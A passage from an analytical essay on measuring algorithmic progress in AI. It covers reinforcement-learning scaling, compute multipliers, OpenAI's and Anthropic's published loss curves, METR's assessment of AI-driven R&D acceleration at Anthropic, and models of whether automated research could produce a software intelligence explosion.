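| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Better pretraining raised the score less over about the same period. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was only 10 points higher. That drop in loss was more than a year's progress at OpenAI's usual rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

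The scores don't seem to be a quirk of Anthropic's version of the index, since Epoch AI rates o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the public version.

This is close to a natural experiment in which pretraining stays the same and only the later training changes. But equal loss doesn't prove that the models share a base. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, almost the same as GPT-4o's, even though they were different models. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a base model could also have improved at something else without its loss changing much. The reasoning models' scores include the benefit of longer answers, and the index contains many of the checkable tasks that reasoning training targets.

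The Claude series is useful because it shows smaller steps. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called 3.6, gained 3 points before Anthropic introduced extended thinking. The 3.7 model gained another 7. The near-identical losses make it more plausible that 3.7 was mostly the older model with more post-training, as Ho and Berg had assumed.

GPT-4.5 could be used to convert the 22-point gain into an equivalent increase in training compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it took. If it took ten times as much as GPT-4o, and the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, then GPT-4.5's ten-point gain would correspond to 10×, o1's 15.5 points to about 35×, and o3's 22 points to about 160×. If GPT-4.5 took only five times as much, o1's gain would be about 12× and o3's about 35×. These estimates are consistent with Ho and Berg's range for individual benchmarks,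 except at the very top, but they depend heavily on the figure assumed for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 also suggests that post-training can replace a good deal of pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluding that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size. This conclusion is reasonable for capability but not for efficiency. OpenAI may also have made algorithmic progress in pretraining by learning to reach GPT-4's loss with a fraction of the compute, which comparing losses alone can't show.

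### Raising the ceiling or getting there faster

The experiments on reinforcement learning itself look more like gradual refinement of training methods, although the jump from GPT-4o to o1 looks like a breakthrough on a chart.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how a model's success rate grows with reinforcement learning compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

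R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises. A change to the method can raise the ceiling or help the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

The difference affects compute-equivalent gains. In this made-up example, both recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. The quick recipe has a midpoint of 1,000 chip-hours and a ceiling of 52%, while the slow one has a midpoint of 3,000 chip-hours and a ceiling of 61%.

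| Chip-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 52% |
| 30,000 | 51% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 52% | 61% |

At 1,000 chip-hours, the slow recipe looks worse than the quick one. To match the slow recipe's result at 10,000 chip-hours, the quick one would need about 68,000, so the slow recipe gives a 6.8× compute gain. No amount of compute would let the quick recipe match the slow one's result at 30,000 chip-hours, so the gain there is undefined.

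Khatri and colleagues found both kinds of change in practice. The order of the problems and the method of normalising rewards mostly affected speed. So did a system in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. This system reduces idle time, so part of its benefit, like FlashAttention's, would not show up in a count of operations.

The ceiling depended on the formula that converts rewards into adjustments and on a numerical mismatch. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer reduced the mismatch, and this small change raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

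The ScaleRL training recipe had a higher performance ceiling than four recipes that other developers had published, yet it only combined existing methods. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long ScaleRL run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

A larger base model also helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a bigger mixture-of-experts model in the same experiments overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Davidson and colleagues had likewise found that step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more. Some of the gain credited to reasoning therefore comes from earlier pretraining. The Transformer's advantage similarly grew with larger training runs.

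It isn't clear how far these curves can be extended. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, without a ceiling. Both fit the observed range very well, because most training runs stop long before a ceiling is visible. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the observed compute, and they were less reliable in coding and planning. This is a very short range, since a new model may use ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last.

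### A method or a pile of tasks?

Patel doubts that better learning methods are the main source of the gains. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he treats reinforcement learning as a way of making training data. The developer uses compute to generate many attempts at a task, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce text like them. On this view, reasoning models count as progress in data, and they improve as developers add tasks and pay specialists to demonstrate and grade the work.

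A product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Trainers build a specialised environment for each kind of task, such as using a bank's website. The product head said that skills carry over to new tasks to some extent but with "fundamental limitations". Scale AI profits if developers need a new environment for every skill, so its view of how well skills carry over deserves some caution.

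The early reasoning models improved on far more benchmarks than we would expect if they had learned only what they practised. This suggests they learned a general skill, at least for problems with checkable answers. The most plausible account is that training models to reason was a real advance, made possible by stronger base models and built largely from known techniques, and that developers have since extended it with more tasks, better training methods and more compute.

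By AECI scores, o1 accounted for roughly 70% of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, or 15.5 of 22 points. The other 6.5 points came as OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold, according to Khatri and colleagues. But the first 15.5 points did not come from a single idea, because o1 was already the product of many choices about tasks and rewards.

### The missing denominator

An efficiency gain is a ratio of compute, but companies rarely disclose how much they use after pretraining. DeepSeek is an exception. Its R1-Zero model took 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the amount used for pretraining. At that level, counting the extra compute hardly matters, since it lowers a 10× gain over pretraining alone to 9.6×.

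With ten times as much reinforcement learning, the extra compute would equal 37.5% of pretraining compute, and the 10× gain would shrink to 7.3×. With a hundred times as much, the gain would shrink to 2.1×. xAI increased its reinforcement learning compute about tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4, so estimates that leave out this compute are becoming less reliable with each generation.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from better methods. If using ten times the compute with o1's recipe would have produced all 6.5 points, there was no algorithmic progress between the two models. If it would have produced only two, most of the improvement came from something else, such as better tasks or a better way of rewarding answers. To find out, outsiders would need OpenAI to publish the compute used for each model and the curve for o1's recipe, measured with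 the same amount of thinking per answer.

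## What have the AI companies' own figures shown?

The leading companies know their own training compute and can compare old and new training recipes directly by running both. They keep most of the results secret, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published part of their records, and Anthropic let METR examine much more.

### How a developer prices a change

No company can afford to test every idea in a full-size training run. Developers usually train the current recipe at several small compute budgets, each perhaps ten times the last, and fit a scaling law to the losses. Then they train the modified recipe at the same budgets and calculate its compute-equivalent gain at each. People in the industry call this gain a compute multiplier.

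The table gives made-up results for two changes, A and B. The current recipe follows the curve from the earlier worked example, L = 1.7 + (C/10^20)^(−0.1).

| Compute (FLOP) | Current loss | Loss with A | Multiplier for A | Loss with B | Multiplier for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.285 | 3.256 | 1.2× | 3.212 | 1.6× |
| 10^19 | 2.959 | 2.936 | 1.2× | 2.926 | 1.3× |
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 2.682 | 1.2× | 2.695 | 1.05× |

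B looks much better in the smallest run, but its advantage shrinks with each larger run and would probably disappear in a large one. A sensible developer would keep A and drop B. But the differences in loss are small. At 10^20 FLOP, A lowers the loss by 0.018, which is easy to mistake for chance if the test set is small or the developer trains each version only once.

According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic experiments that pass an early test go to the people who decide on the large runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before committing compute.

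In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading company regularly finds these multipliers, frequently small ones (about 1.2×), sometimes medium ones (about 2×) and once in a while a very large one (about 10×). He guessed that the total came to about 4× a year, and contrasted this with the 1.68× that his team at OpenAI had published in 2020, which is Hernandez and Brown's estimate from image classifiers.

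To reach 4× a year, a company would need about eight small gains of 1.2× each year, two medium gains of 2× each year, or one very large gain of 10× every 20 months. Many mixtures would also work. For example, one very large gain, four medium ones and ten small ones over five years would multiply to about 1,000×, which is equivalent to 4× a year. On a log scale, the very large gain would supply a third of that progress, the medium ones 40% and the small ones about a quarter. I made up the frequencies in this example because Amodei didn't give any, so we can't tell from his account how concentrated the gains were.

 

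The 4× also measures more than savings in FLOP. Amodei's examples are in dollars, and he counts more efficient use of chips, and even new generations of chips, among the things that shift the curve. But he treats reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as something new to scale. That may be part of why his guess is lower than Anson Ho's 10× a year, which covers all kinds of training.

Amodei used the trend to argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not made an unusual leap with its V3 model. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, while DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million. At 4× a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost 3 to 4 times less by then. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a cost up to 8 times lower would have been normal. He still credited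 DeepSeek with real innovations, mostly in engineering efficiency, including a way to push mixture of experts further than before.

The argument depends on Amodei's own guesses for both the trend and the quality gap, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. But it illustrates why a cheap new model is weak evidence of a breakthrough. He also points out that companies spend their savings on better models instead of cheaper ones, so the trend is hard to see in their budgets.

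### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits on development. OpenAI reported the loss on its internal codebase, the number it relies on most to judge its pretraining. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability each model gave the right token was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

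Most of the fall came late. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was still at 0.876. At the yearly pace Cotra and colleagues estimated, falling from there to 0.76 would have taken more than five years.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, though AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. The explanation does not separate the effect of research from that of compute, which is the most important distinction for measuring algorithmic progress.

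### Why the curve can't separate methods from compute

Converting a fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute requires knowing the loss floor, which OpenAI doesn't know for its code. The table shows results for several possible floors, using an exponent of 0.154 derived from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to ordinary text.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's loss above the floor | Recent model's loss above the floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
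|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 73× |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3,400× |

The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because a researcher who assumed a lower floor would also fit a smaller exponent. With no floor and the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, for example, the first row would become 37×. Still, the same published losses could reflect very different amounts of progress. OpenAI warns that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in capability.

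Even if we knew the floor, we could calculate only the total growth in effective compute, which combines increases in training compute with better methods. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and effective compute grew 19×. If the recent model used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, better methods supplied a factor of about 2. If it used only twice as much, they supplied almost 10. OpenAI could do this calculation, but outsiders can't without the compute figures.

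Tokenizers can also distort a loss curve. If a model predicts a file of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. A new tokenizer that splits the same file into 900 longer tokens would raise the average to 1.00, even if the model predicted the file exactly as well. A tokenizer that splits it into more, shorter tokens would lower the average, which would look like progress. Losses from different generations of models are comparable only if the developer corrects for this, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

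The choice of test text also affects the results. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If a company adds more code to its training data, loss on its codebase should fall faster than loss on novels. And if recent models wrote some of the test code, that code may be easier for later models to predict than human code.

### Anthropic's models used less compute than outsiders thought

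In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published the loss curve of the Claude models in reply to Pachocki. According to IT之家, he welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, since reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. He also warned that developers could game the measure once a limit depended on it.

Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. That ceiling is about 170 times what DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

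Anthropic had made a similar correction before. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduces, a writer says the company told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't belong in the 10^26 FLOP class, and that its training had cost only some tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic said at the time that future models would be much bigger.

How such corrections change the estimated rate of progress depends on which models outsiders got wrong. Suppose they have the right figure for a 2024 model but estimate 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its 2026 successor when the true figure is 10^26. The correction doesn't change the capability gain, so better methods must account for an extra factor of 3, or about 1.7× a year over two years. An estimate of 6× a year would rise to about 10×.

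If outsiders overestimated both models by a factor of 3, the errors would cancel and the rate would stay at 6×.

Overestimating the older model's compute makes progress look faster than it was, especially in estimates of catch-up progress. Suppose a leading model appears to have used 18 times as much compute as a model that matches it a year later. If the leader used only a third of the compute estimated, the compute needed fell by 6×, not 18×. Kaplan's correction would therefore raise estimates based on the growth in capability at the frontier if the overestimates were larger for recent models, but it could lower some of the steepest rates from lines through successive low-compute models.

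Nobody outside Anthropic can make these adjustments properly, because a ceiling for "most" models doesn't give the compute of any one of them. For the same reason, readers can't check Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated, though it is plausible and he is in a position to know.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses much fuller records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

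The team interviewed about 15 staff members and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and surveys. METR's list of the data, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, improvements in data efficiency, and records that credit progress to particular staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

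Records like these could help a great deal in establishing whether a few large innovations or many small ones produced the gains, but the public can't see them. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence.

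Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster too. Because of the redactions, the public version contains much better evidence about the pace of progress than about what causes it.

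METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newest internal models.

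Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

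METR lists reasons this judgement could be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But some growth rates rose again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

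### What doubling the pace requires

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may have kept growing and contributed to the scores, but its growth did not speed up.

If compute has kept growing at the same pace, the other sources of Anthropic's progress must have accelerated by more than the total did. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the earlier progress. When the total rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9, compute's share stays at 0.5 and the rest rises from 0.5 to 1.4, which is 2.8 times as fast. If compute had supplied only a quarter, the rest would have to be 2.2 times as fast.

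If methods had been improving efficiency at Amodei's 4× a year, a pace 2.8 times as fast on a log scale would be 4^2.8, or about 49× a year. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the overall acceleration, the same calculation gives 12× a year.

The 49× figure is a rough estimate. The calculation assumes that a point on AECI always corresponds to the same proportional increase in compute, and because the pace is in an exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in the result. The calculation also counts better training tasks as better methods, and some of those tasks probably resemble the benchmarks. Still, if AECI scores are rising much faster and compute isn't growing any faster, algorithmic progress has sped up considerably by the usual definition.

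### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements tend to get harder to find, so a faster pace would need a large increase in some other input. METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

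In informal polls and interviews, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This gain in personal productivity is hard to compare with a doubling of the company's progress, because people may overestimate the benefit, spend the saved time on less valuable work, or wait for experiments that AI can't shorten. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

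In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more of it when they become more productive. Compute used for experiments isn't counted in the training compute of the finished models, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase.

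Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stayed the same, research labor would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If both inputs doubled, the rate would also double, and on a log scale labor would account for 55% of the acceleration. Because labor includes work by both people and AI, AI's share would be smaller than that if Anthropic had also hired more researchers. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below 50% once R&D compute is counted, and that this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

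The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, one could also credit AI with the benefit of that compute. If it would have bought the compute anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is the better answer. Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that the two inputs grew together, whereas METR saw internal data that Anthropic won't publish.

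## What happens if compute stops growing or AI does the research?

If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic progress is 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. If developers then stop increasing the size of their training runs, how fast models improve depends on where the 3× came from.

Algorithmic progress may have raised effective compute 3× a year through new ideas, each of which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If so, researchers can keep finding such ideas after training compute stops growing, and effective compute still grows 3× a year. But the 3× could also have come from one old idea whose advantage over the reference algorithm triples whenever training compute quadruples. In that case, the advantage stops growing when training compute does.

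| Growth in training compute | Effective compute, gains from new ideas | Effective compute, gains from scaling an old idea |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 12× a year | 12× a year |
| 2× a year | 6× a year | 3.5× a year |
| None | 3× a year | no growth |

After three years of constant compute, effective compute has grown 27-fold in one case and not at all in the other. A trend line fitted before compute stopped growing would have been the same in both cases.

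The LSTM experiments suggest that much of the gain in pretraining up to 2023 depended on growing compute, but better data and post-training may depend on it less. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning also needs scale, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

The difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. If new ideas made training 3× more efficient each year, then after three years a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that used to take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the gains came only from scaling, the cap would stay effective. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence makes such caps more effective and weakens the case for also restricting research. Scale dependence also makes research harder to suppress if compute keeps growing, because scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer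 would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

### Cheap to find, expensive to use

Researchers use compute in experiments to find and test ideas, and developers use it in the final training run, where ideas that depend on scale produce their gains. A limit on one use need not limit the other.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used in the experiments behind algorithmic innovations. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3 and their predecessors, and for each one added up the compute used to train all the models in the publication that introduced it. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much.

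Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Among the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). The amount of compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more.

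Barnett also found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps may have more effect later, because if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

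However, the count gives each innovation the same weight, so half of the innovations need not account for half of the gains. The Transformer fits easily under both caps, but most of its estimated value came from training runs far above them. The count also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may use most of the compute needed to develop an idea that looks unimpressive in small models. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so the amounts actually used overstate what was needed.

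### A forecast for a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on the assumption that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Their model has two parts:

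Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A·C is effective compute, which F converts into a time horizon. In the second equation, dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves, λ determines how much it helps to run more experiments, and β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If E grows at a constant exponential rate, A's exponential growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers split compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 14.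 A milestone six doublings away would then take seven years instead of three and a half.

A third possibility, beyond the two in the opening example, is that progress comes from new ideas, but finding them takes more and more compute. If compute for both training and experiments stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more slowly each year.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for the more reliable model because more progress is still needed to reach it when the slowdown begins.

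If algorithms stay the same, the model predicts that time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute when both are plotted on log scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. After allowing for differences in level between the families, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The test covers only two families, however, and the horizons rose less steeply for the largest models.

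The stronger assumption is that research labor doesn't limit progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, so leaving them out makes little difference. But the model assumes that even a very large number of AI researchers couldn't make up for a shortage of compute.

The slowdown has not happened so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Growth in the time horizon has also sped up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. The proportional rule could explain this only if compute growth had also more than doubled, but METR found that faster growth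 in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

### The returns to research

AI systems already do part of the research. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (cited by Chan and colleagues). If AI could do all of the research, a company could expand its research workforce without hiring anyone or buying more chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

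Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. These AI researchers would improve the software, which would let the company run even more of them. But ideas get harder to find, so it isn't clear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

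This question is usually framed in terms of the returns to research, r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines r so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and nothing else limits progress.

Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months and r is 1.5. Efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and so does the workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but with 2.8 times the workforce it takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.7, efficiency and the workforce grow by a factor of only 1.6, so the next doubling takes almost 15 months.

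| Doubling of cumulative research | Time, r = 1.5 | Total efficiency gain | Time, r = 0.7 | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 2.8× | 12 months | 1.6× |
| Second | 8.5 months | 8× | 14.8 months | 2.6× |
| Third | 6 months | 23× | 18.2 months | 4.3× |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 64× | 22.4 months | 7× |

If r is above 1, the improvements more than offset the extra work, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each step takes longer than the last.

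With r at 1.5, the model breaks down after about 41 months, when the doublings become so short that efficiency becomes infinite. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. So an r above 1 makes an acceleration possible but doesn't determine how far it would go.

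### A faster rate raises r, and scale dependence lowers it

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4× a year since late 2022, a rate of 0.86 in natural logarithms. If efficiency grows 3× a year, its rate is 1.10, so r is about 1.3. The table shows how r changes with the measured rate of progress and with the share of that progress, in logarithms, that would remain if training compute stopped growing.

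| Measured progress | Share that remains at constant compute | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | all | 1.3 |
| 10× a year | all | 2.7 |
| 3× a year | half | 0.6 |
| 10× a year | half | 1.3 |

Anson Ho makes both corrections in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Many earlier estimates of r used a rate of 3× a year. He now prefers 10×, which he says should raise r several-fold. In this calculation r only about doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. But Ho also thinks earlier estimates drastically overstated r because they credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

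The size of the second correction is uncertain. Forethought, whose researchers have developed much of the argument for an intelligence explosion, accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. According to its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), that would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Counting only the scale-invariant innovations would lower r much further. Tadepalli takes their contribution from the older version of the LSTM study, which implies gains of about 9% a year and an r of only 0.1. This r is too low as a general estimate because it excludes the Transformer, which would have been a large improvement even if training compute had never grown. The estimate also compares efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 with staff growth since late 2022.

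Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* shows how this problem can affect forecasts. It attributes half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software, then holds compute constant and simulates only the software half. If some of the progress credited to software came from scaling up old ideas, the simulated progress starts too fast.

Published estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill used the number of research papers to measure effort in three areas of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals together run from 0.4 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues averaged the three estimates and calculated that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck.

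Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The model's second condition is that AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough to prevent the tasks only people can do from holding up progress. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the effect of a shortage.

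### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

Suppose research output is proportional to

(experiment compute)^(2/3) × (research labor)^(1/3)

Ho and Whitfill chose these exponents because about two thirds of spending on AI research goes to compute. If experiment compute stays constant, doubling the workforce raises research output by only 26%, and the effective r falls to a third. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, the same estimates become about 0.7 to 1.0.

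These formulas assume that extra labor always helps to some extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labor. Their two models gave opposite answers. Labor was a good substitute when they counted all research compute together. But when they allowed for experiments that have to grow with the largest training runs, labor could hardly replace compute, so extra AI researchers would mostly have to wait for chips.

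Between these extremes, more labor helps only up to a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, sets out a version of the economists' argument in which unlimited superintelligent labor would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labor and compute have equal weight, the ceiling in this formula is 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ is negative when a fixed amount of either input caps the speed of progress. The ceiling is 32× at ρ = −0.2 but only 2× at ρ = −1. A 30-fold speedup would still compress a year of progress into 12 days, so even a real ceiling might not prevent dramatic change.

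Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out. Whether this removes the bottleneck depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each a hundredth the size of its final training run. If an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the company run 1,000. If it has to remain a hundredth the size of the final run to be informative, the company can still run only 100, because more efficient algorithms improve the final model without reducing the FLOP used to train it.

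The evidence is mixed on how far small experiments can be trusted. Small experiments ranked training datasets fairly reliably but also led to the mistaken rule for balancing model size against data.

### Are there enough ideas that work at today's scale?

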